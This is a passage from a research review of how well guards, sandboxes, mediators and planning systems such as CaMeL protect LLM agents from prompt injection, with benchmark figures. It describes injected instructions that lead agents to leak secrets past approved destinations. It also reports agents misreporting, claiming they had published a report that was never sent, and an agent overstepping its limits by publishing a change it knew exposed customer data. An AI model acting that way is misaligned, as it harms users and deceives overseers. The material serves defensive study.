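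*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to others. The tests enabled no policies over labels, so the results measure only the effect of separating control from data. Average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the drop came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so its results provide no evidence on whether CaMeL helps.

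All the remaining attacks succeeded where one agent instructed another. The first agent put text from a tool into its instruction, and the second treated the whole instruction as coming from a trusted user. When agents had to pass such text separately from their instructions, no attack succeeded.

CaMeL needs accurate descriptions of what tools return as well as what they do. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before deciding how to use it, but the privileged model has to write code for output it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the output format to every tool description. The labels also depend on someone correctly declaring which tools return trusted data and who may read it. The labels would not reveal an email tool that makes extra copies, because the copying happens inside the tool, where the interpreter doesn't track values.

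### AgentKernel's limits on the running tool

*AgentKernel* proposes restricting the tools themselves by giving each one a manifest that declares the files, network access and programs it needs. When the agent calls a tool, fast rules check the call against the manifest and the agent's own permissions. If the call is ambiguous or could have a large impact, a language model also assesses whether the call fits the user's goal, and may ask a person to confirm.

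If the call passes, the system computes a list of the file paths and network destinations the tool may use. The permissions behind this list are the intersection of what the developer, the operator and the current context allow:

*S*<sub>effective</sub> = *S*<sub>developer</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>operator</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>context</sub>.

A careless grant of permission from one party can't override a stricter limit from another. Before the tool starts, a privileged program loads the list into the kernel through eBPF. The limits apply to the tool and every process it starts, and the system pauses any process that tries to exceed them.

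For `npm test`, a list that allows the project folder but no outside hosts would stop the coverage upload in `posttest`, even if nobody had read that script. It would also break tests that need to download data, so someone still has to know what an ordinary test run requires. For the email to Dana, a list containing only the company's mail server would stop a local `send_email` tool from contacting another company directly. Neither Progent's rule nor CaMeL's labels would prevent that.

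This design relies less on the tool's description than the other two do, but it still relies on the manifest. A malicious tool could declare that it needs the extra destination, which would then be blocked only if the developer, the operator or the context excluded it. The paper leaves open who should write an agent's permissions and how to check manifests against what tools actually do. Limits on destinations also don't restrict content, so they wouldn't stop the mail server from making the extra copy, since the agent's machine would make only the one permitted connection.

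AgentKernel has no published security or utility figures yet, so the case for its advantage over argument rules rests on its design. The measurements of restriction's drawbacks come from Progent and CaMeL.

### What restrictions cost in finished tasks

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared several defenses on AgentDojo using 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Each model ran the agent and wrote any policy or program the defense required. CapLite, the researchers' own system, uses ordinary code to set the limits.

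| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed, no attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Progent prevented about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 97% in its designers' test with GPT-4o. The models often wrote policies that allowed the attack, and those policies also made the agents fail some legitimate tasks. CaMeL mostly erred by stopping legitimate tasks rather than by allowing attacks. In 68% of cases, one model, Granite-4.2-8B, failed to write a program that ran, usually because it returned no code.

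An agent that does nothing can't carry out an attack, so a low attack success rate can be misleading. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7 and found 5,581 attacked runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. *SecureClaw* (2026) recorded no successful attacks against CaMeL in 629 attempts, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack.

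Restrictions may reduce task completion less when the model is more capable. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was smaller but still substantial, at 13.4 points. Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's capability and how often its policies or programs failed, though they tested much smaller models.

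Open-ended work makes it harder to write the whole plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a desktop computer. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo. The planner has to account for the different states the computer might be in before it has seen any of them.

CapLite requires users to state exactly what they want. It commits to a list of actions before reading any outside data, and performs an action only if every argument that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a file, matches a value in the user's request. "Email the summary to dana@example.com" would pass, but "email it to the project lead" would make CapLite stop and prompt the user.

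No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, but CapLite completed fewer than half as many tasks as an unrestricted agent. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the model had left a necessary action out of its plan. The demand for exact wording was a smaller factor, since requests for confirmation, which the test counted as failures, accounted for only 8–12% of failed tasks. Real users may name recipients and amounts less often than benchmark tasks do, which would make confirmations more common.

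Even CapLite depends on how tools are described. It classifies a tool as read-only if the first verbs in its name and documentation are words like "get" or "list". It would misclassify a tool called `get_report` that also deleted the report.

### Which policies a guard can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which policies a guard could enforce perfectly if it had to decide before each action and couldn't undo the action. To enforce a policy perfectly, the guard must prevent every violation, whatever the agent proposes, and must never block or alter any action in a sequence that complies with the policy.

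Ray proves that a guard can do this, for any policy that permits at least one sequence of actions, if and only if two conditions hold:

- The policy is a safety property, meaning that every violation becomes certain after some finite number of actions, so that nothing later can repair it.
- The guard can always compute, from the facts available to it, whether the actions so far include such a violation.

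A daily limit on transfers meets both conditions. The guard keeps a running total and blocks any transfer that would exceed the limit. The rule "Send nothing after the user revokes access" also meets both conditions.

A guard that can only allow or block actions cannot enforce the rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation." The confirmation could always come later, so the guard can't establish a violation by waiting, however long it waits. If it allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to comply.

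The proof generalizes this example. If the two conditions hold, the guard can refuse exactly the actions that would make a violation certain, and a compliant agent never proposes one. If a policy isn't a safety property, some forbidden sequence looks acceptable after any finite number of steps. The guard has to allow each step because the agent might still comply, so it allows the whole sequence.

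Staging actions, as Cordon does, avoids this limit because the system can hold the payment until the confirmation is ready. A designer could also choose a stricter policy that a guard can enforce, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed".

The theorem assumes that the guard's facts are correct. A recipient's address is in the tool call, so a guard can compare it with an approved list without a language model. But deciding whether a message contains personal data requires a judgement, which may be wrong. Restrictions on arguments help partly because they replace such judgements with facts that a program can check.

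What a monitor records also limits how accurate a fallible judge can be. For single decisions, Ray states that no combination of models or rules can achieve a lower false positive rate at a given miss rate than the guard's information allows, assuming that the guard doesn't influence what the agent proposes. Even when the miss rate is small, repeated attempts make a miss more likely. If a judge misses 5% of violations and an agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

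Ray tried setting thresholds that would guarantee a low miss rate for 23 judges, using 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo. For a guaranteed miss rate of at most 5%, the method's thresholds made every judge block everything. This is weak evidence about the judges, because the method needs at least 19 harmful examples to certify 5%, and splitting the data in half left only 17 or 18. At 10%, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attack goals but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks. A designer who wants such a guarantee therefore needs a good collection of harmful examples as well as a good judge.

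In practice, a guard influences what the agent proposes next. Ray ran an agent 949 times on AgentDojo with and without a guard based on a 3-billion-parameter model. The guard reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A guard based on a 7-billion-parameter model blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks succeeded.

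In another comparison of 389 matched runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the 7-billion-parameter guard and 22 succeeded only with it. When a guard blocks an action, the agent tries something else, and sometimes that second action carries out the attack. A designer therefore has to run the agent with the guard in place to learn the guard's effect, because its scores on recorded actions alone can't predict it.

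## What happens when a guard, a sandbox and a mediator are combined?

Guards and sandboxes have different weaknesses, so using both should stop more than either does alone. But a strict sandbox blocks work the user wants, such as an upload. Designers can allow that work by adding a mediator, a trusted component outside the sandbox that performs approved actions on the agent's behalf. *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a November 2026 study from Suprep AI Labs, measured what all three together stop and what they let through.

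### A status report with a secret in it

In the study's central case, a coding agent has to send a status report to an approved service. The sandbox has no network connection, so the mediator sends the request from the host machine if the guard approves it. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the project's documentation that tells the agent to include a settings file containing a secret. The policy lets the agent read that file, because ordinary work often requires it, but forbids sending the secret to anyone, including the approved service.

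The guard and the sandbox have different information about each action:

| Action | What the guard has | What the sandbox has |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the call | The file the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path in the call | Whether that file is writable |
| Send a web request | The service's name and the message | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The command string | The mounted files and the network boundary |

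In a separate test, agents tried to write to a protected file through a link. The guard checked only the path in the call and allowed the write, while the sandbox blocked it because the operating system had resolved the link. The guard is better placed to check an upload because it receives the message, while the sandbox receives only the destination.

### Results for five configurations

The guard's rules forbade writing to protected files, contacting an unapproved service and running a few suspicious kinds of shell command. The sandbox cut off the network and made the protected files read-only. One configuration also added a content check to the mediator, which stored the lines of the settings file at the start of each run and refused any message that contained one of them.

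The researchers first wrote a set of seven attack tasks and four harmless ones, then a larger set of 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones. They ran each task twice in each of the five configurations, for 110 runs with the first set and 300 with the second. A run counted as harmful if the secret reached a server, if the agent contacted the unapproved service, or if a protected file changed.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first set | Harmless runs completed, first set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless runs completed, larger set |
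|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

With the sandbox alone, the agent completed every harmless task that stayed on the machine and failed every one that required an upload. Adding the mediator made all the uploads work again, but it also sent out secrets in two attack runs in the first set and four in the larger set. In the larger set, the guard alone let through four disclosures and two changes to protected files. Adding the sandbox and mediator stopped the file changes, but four disclosures still occurred.

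The content check prevented both disclosures in the first set without blocking any harmless upload. In the larger set it missed two disclosures, both on the same task, because the secret was sent in a form that didn't match a stored line.

A user looking only at the finished work would probably not have noticed the harm. All 70 attack runs in the first set, including the 11 harmful ones, passed the test for the user's own task, although some of these tests were easy.

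The results are good evidence that this failure can happen, but weak evidence of how often it happens. All the runs used one local model with about 8 billion parameters, and the attacks did not adapt to the defenses. Many attacks also failed without any defense, so the sandbox's zero counts include runs where there was nothing to stop. Even if every run were independent, 0 of 14 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and 0 of 36 with a rate as high as 8%. An earlier replication of the larger set gave the same harm counts, except that the content check missed one disclosure instead of two.

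### Approving a destination does not approve the message

The guard received the whole message but checked only where it was going. Let *D* be the set of approved destinations, and *M*<sub>*d*</sub> the set of messages that destination *d* may receive. The guard allowed a request to send message *m* to *d* whenever

*d* ∈ *D*,

but the policy required

*d* ∈ *D* and *m* ∈ *M*<sub>*d*</sub>.

The guard's record here contained enough information for a better rule to block the disclosure, unlike in the cases where a harmful action and a harmless one produce identical records.

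The sandbox couldn't make up for the guard's incomplete rule, because the mediated request never passed through the sandbox. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. A mediator therefore needs its own rule about what it may send, or it will send any request the guard wrongly approves.

The researchers also tested the combination with existing products. SafeAgents is a guard that scans proposed calls and can send suspicious ones to another model to judge, and OpenShell is a sandbox for agents. In one attack that disguised the secret, SafeAgents alone let the secret out in both runs. OpenShell alone blocked both the secret and the status report. When both products were combined with a mediator, the report and the secret got through in both runs. The researchers used their own mediator, which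 did not check content, so the result does not show a flaw in either product.

Restricting destinations is still worthwhile. In tests in *Silent Egress* (2026), a list of approved domains blocked every attempt to send data out, while under a stricter system prompt the agent still followed the hidden instructions in two-thirds of runs. The Suprep guard also prevented the disclosures to the unapproved service in the first set.

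The remaining weakness is common. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares defenses that work outside the model and finds that most control actions well but do poorly with data leaving the system. Claude Code's proxy has the same limit by default, and Docker's *Network policies* documentation warns of it too. Docker's network log lists each host, the rule that matched, the last access and the number of requests, so a status report containing a password would look the same as one without.

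*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) found this weakness with a different design. Its system puts the agent in a sandbox whose only exit is a broker, which works like a mediator. The broker works out which file, program or address a request will actually affect before deciding whether to allow it. Of 74 attacks, 66 succeeded against a simple list of approved tools, 56 against that list with a command sandbox, and two against the broker. Both attacks that got past the broker hid a secret in traffic to an approved address.

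The broker also held 14 of the attacks for a person to review, so its overall protection depends partly on the reviewer. The broker completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defense, and found and fixed eight flaws in the broker while building the tests and reviewing the code, so an outside attacker might do better.

### Rules about what a message may contain

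A content check that looks for known secrets has to recognize every form a secret could take. A stricter approach is to list the messages the mediator may send. Suprep tested this in a further 12 runs of one attack task and its harmless counterpart. The rule accepted four exact messages: a short status line, or that line with an encoded copy of a public file, each with or without a final line break.

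The rule blocked both attacks and both harmless uploads. The harmless messages had the right content, but the agent had written the two characters `\n` where the rule required an actual line break. The project's instructions also wrote the line break as `\n`.

The researchers then changed the rule to convert line breaks to one standard form, decode the attached copy and compare it with the public file. In four new runs, the revised rule blocked both attacks and allowed both harmless uploads. Checking content therefore doesn't necessarily block harmless work; the first rule did so because of formatting differences.

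Four runs on a task already used to find the problem are only a demonstration. The task was also unusually easy to write a rule for, because the designer knew in advance everything the agent could legitimately send. If a user asks an agent to summarize the week's changes and send the summary to a customer, nobody can list the acceptable messages beforehand, so the mediator has to judge whether the summary contains anything private.

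A rule can also depend on what the agent has read. In a separate 72-run study, one configuration refused all uploads and shell commands after the agent opened the secrets file. It stopped every observed disclosure, but in the harmless version of that task, where the user had asked the agent to check the file, it also refused all five upload attempts and all five shell commands.

A more selective rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) blocks an email only if both sensitive data and untrusted text have entered the agent's context. It prevented the leak and allowed the harmless email in all five test scenarios, while a prompt warning the agent not to leak data failed in all five. But the rule might still have blocked the harmless status report in the Suprep study. That task required the agent to read both the secrets file and the project's instructions, so the rule would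 block the upload if it treated those instructions as untrusted.

A designer can also keep the secret away from the agent. Claude Code has an optional feature that gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real credential, according to Anthropic. The proxy inserts the real value when a command contacts an approved host. If an injected instruction makes the agent send the credential elsewhere, the recipient gets only the placeholder. Users can name the hosts that may receive each credential. If they don't, the proxy inserts it in requests to every approved host. The feature doesn't protect customer records or source code that the agent has to read.

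These options suggest that the trade-off between containment and completed tasks depends on how precisely a designer can describe the permitted work. *LivePI* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against a two-layer defense, which had little effect on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. The defense included seven rules written for sensitive resources, such as digital wallets, in the test environments. A new deployment would need its own rules before anyone could expect similar results.

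### Measuring what arrived

The Suprep study measured disclosures and file changes independently of the defenses' own logs. Before each run, the researchers placed a new random marker in the secrets file, started two local web servers and recorded a hash of each file. Afterwards, they searched the data the servers had received for the marker and checked the files against their original hashes. A disclosure therefore counted even if every defense had approved it.

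A log of blocked calls would not have shown the most serious failures, because the guard had allowed those requests. It would also have counted a blocked status report as a success, just like a blocked attack.

Some blocks don't involve a judgement. In the SafeAgents tests, 18 calls reached the judging model, but on 12 of them it hit its limit of 256 output tokens before giving a verdict. SafeAgents blocked those calls by default. The 80-run results exclude the 12 affected runs instead of counting them as successful defenses. In a later replay of the same inputs with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model recommended blocking all 18 calls, so its judgement was probably sound, although the original log was not evidence of that.

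The agent's final report was also unreliable. After each of the four refusals under the exact-message rule, the agent said it had published the status report, but the server had received nothing and the agent had not tried again.

Checking an agent's effects can also miss harm. In the 72-run study, the researchers' detector found five disguised disclosures, but a later decoding procedure found three more. Two of these were in runs with only the guard, which raised the guard-only count from two harmful runs in six to four in six. The original figures had therefore overstated the guard's effectiveness. The researchers kept both counts and noted that their wider search still covered only certain forms of disclosure. Their file checks could also miss a change that the agent reversed before the run ended.

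Total scores can hide how a defense fails. Under the study's stricter test, every configuration completed 2 of 6 harmless runs, which makes the defenses look equally disruptive to harmless tasks. Most of the failures came from the line-break problem, which occurred with or without a defense. The action logs showed that some configurations had allowed the harmless uploads while others had refused them. A log of blocked calls can help explain why a task failed, but it isn't a suitable measure of harm.

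In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found similar problems in Agent Security Bench, a widely used test. Where they could attribute a fall in attack success to a defense, 35–69% of the stopped attacks ended without the agent calling any tool, and the benchmark counted these as failed attacks. It also reported 0% attack success for runs where the model's server had rejected every request.

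Irrelevant details affected the results too. Changing a random setting in the test program reordered the tools, which altered up to 17% of one agent's outcomes. When Bounite and Iklassov gave seven judging models the same evidence in a different order, six changed their decisions on 17–91% of the 98 proposed actions. A designer comparing two guards should therefore repeat the test with different orderings before treating a small difference as real.

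A benchmark can also score a tool's message instead of its effect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark that reported a successful write to a patient record to the agent when no record had changed, and then graded that message. Checking the final state avoids this error but can miss valid solutions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found eight that a benchmark's state checkers had missed because the agent took an unexpected route.

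Scores are more informative when they record what the agent attempted as well as what happened. *CIBER* (2026) gives separate scores to a real breach, an attempt that the environment stopped and a refusal by the agent. This distinguishes a good sandbox from a cautious agent, which a single attack success rate can't do.

### A larger test of real effects

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured effects on a much larger scale in *V³AST-Bench*. They built 212 software tasks that each contain a risk, and paired each with a harmless version of the same work. They ran 11 models in five harnesses, using 51 of the possible combinations, for 86,496 trials. Programs checked server logs, files, databases and the behavior of the finished code to see whether a specified harm had occurred. For example, the server logs can show that a package's installation script sent out passwords, even if the agent's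 own record shows only a successful installation.

The harmless versions are meant to keep agents from appearing safe only because they can't do the work. A risky task counted toward the safety score only if the agent had completed the task's harmless version in all four attempts. The task was then scored as harmful if the agent caused the specified harm in any of four risky runs. The table gives some of the results.

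| Model and harness | Eligible tasks with verified harm | Harmless versions completed in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 20.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Codex | 24.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 63.6% | 97.2% |
| GLM-5.3 in Mini-SWE-agent | 28.4% | 96.2% |
| GLM-5.3 in Codex | 77.0% | 96.2% |

The 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 is a share of tasks, not runs. If one harmful run in four is enough to count a task, the share of runs that caused harm could be anywhere from about 5% to 21%. Feng and colleagues adjusted tasks until a small model could usually be led into causing harm, so the figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday work.

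Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally capable on the harmless versions but had very different harm rates. GLM-5.3's harm rate almost tripled when it moved from Mini-SWE-agent to Codex, although its score on the harmless versions stayed the same. Feng and colleagues suggest that a harness's instructions to keep working can weaken an agent's decision to stop. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 recognized that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the change.

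Another agent tested a suspicious program on copied files in a folder it called a sandbox. The folder did not restrict where the program could write, and the checker found ten junk files in the real project. The agent was right to distrust the program but wrong to think the folder would contain it.

Feng and colleagues turned off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and built-in sandbox, so their harm rates describe agents without those protections and don't test the Suprep combination at a larger scale. Evaluations that do test guards often don't check real effects. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested guards on 580 scenarios but used simulated tool responses and a language model as the judge. To find out whether a combination of defenses works at scale, researchers could run tasks like those in V³AST-Bench with the guard, sandbox and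 mediator switched on, and count both the harm and the harmless work that the defenses block.
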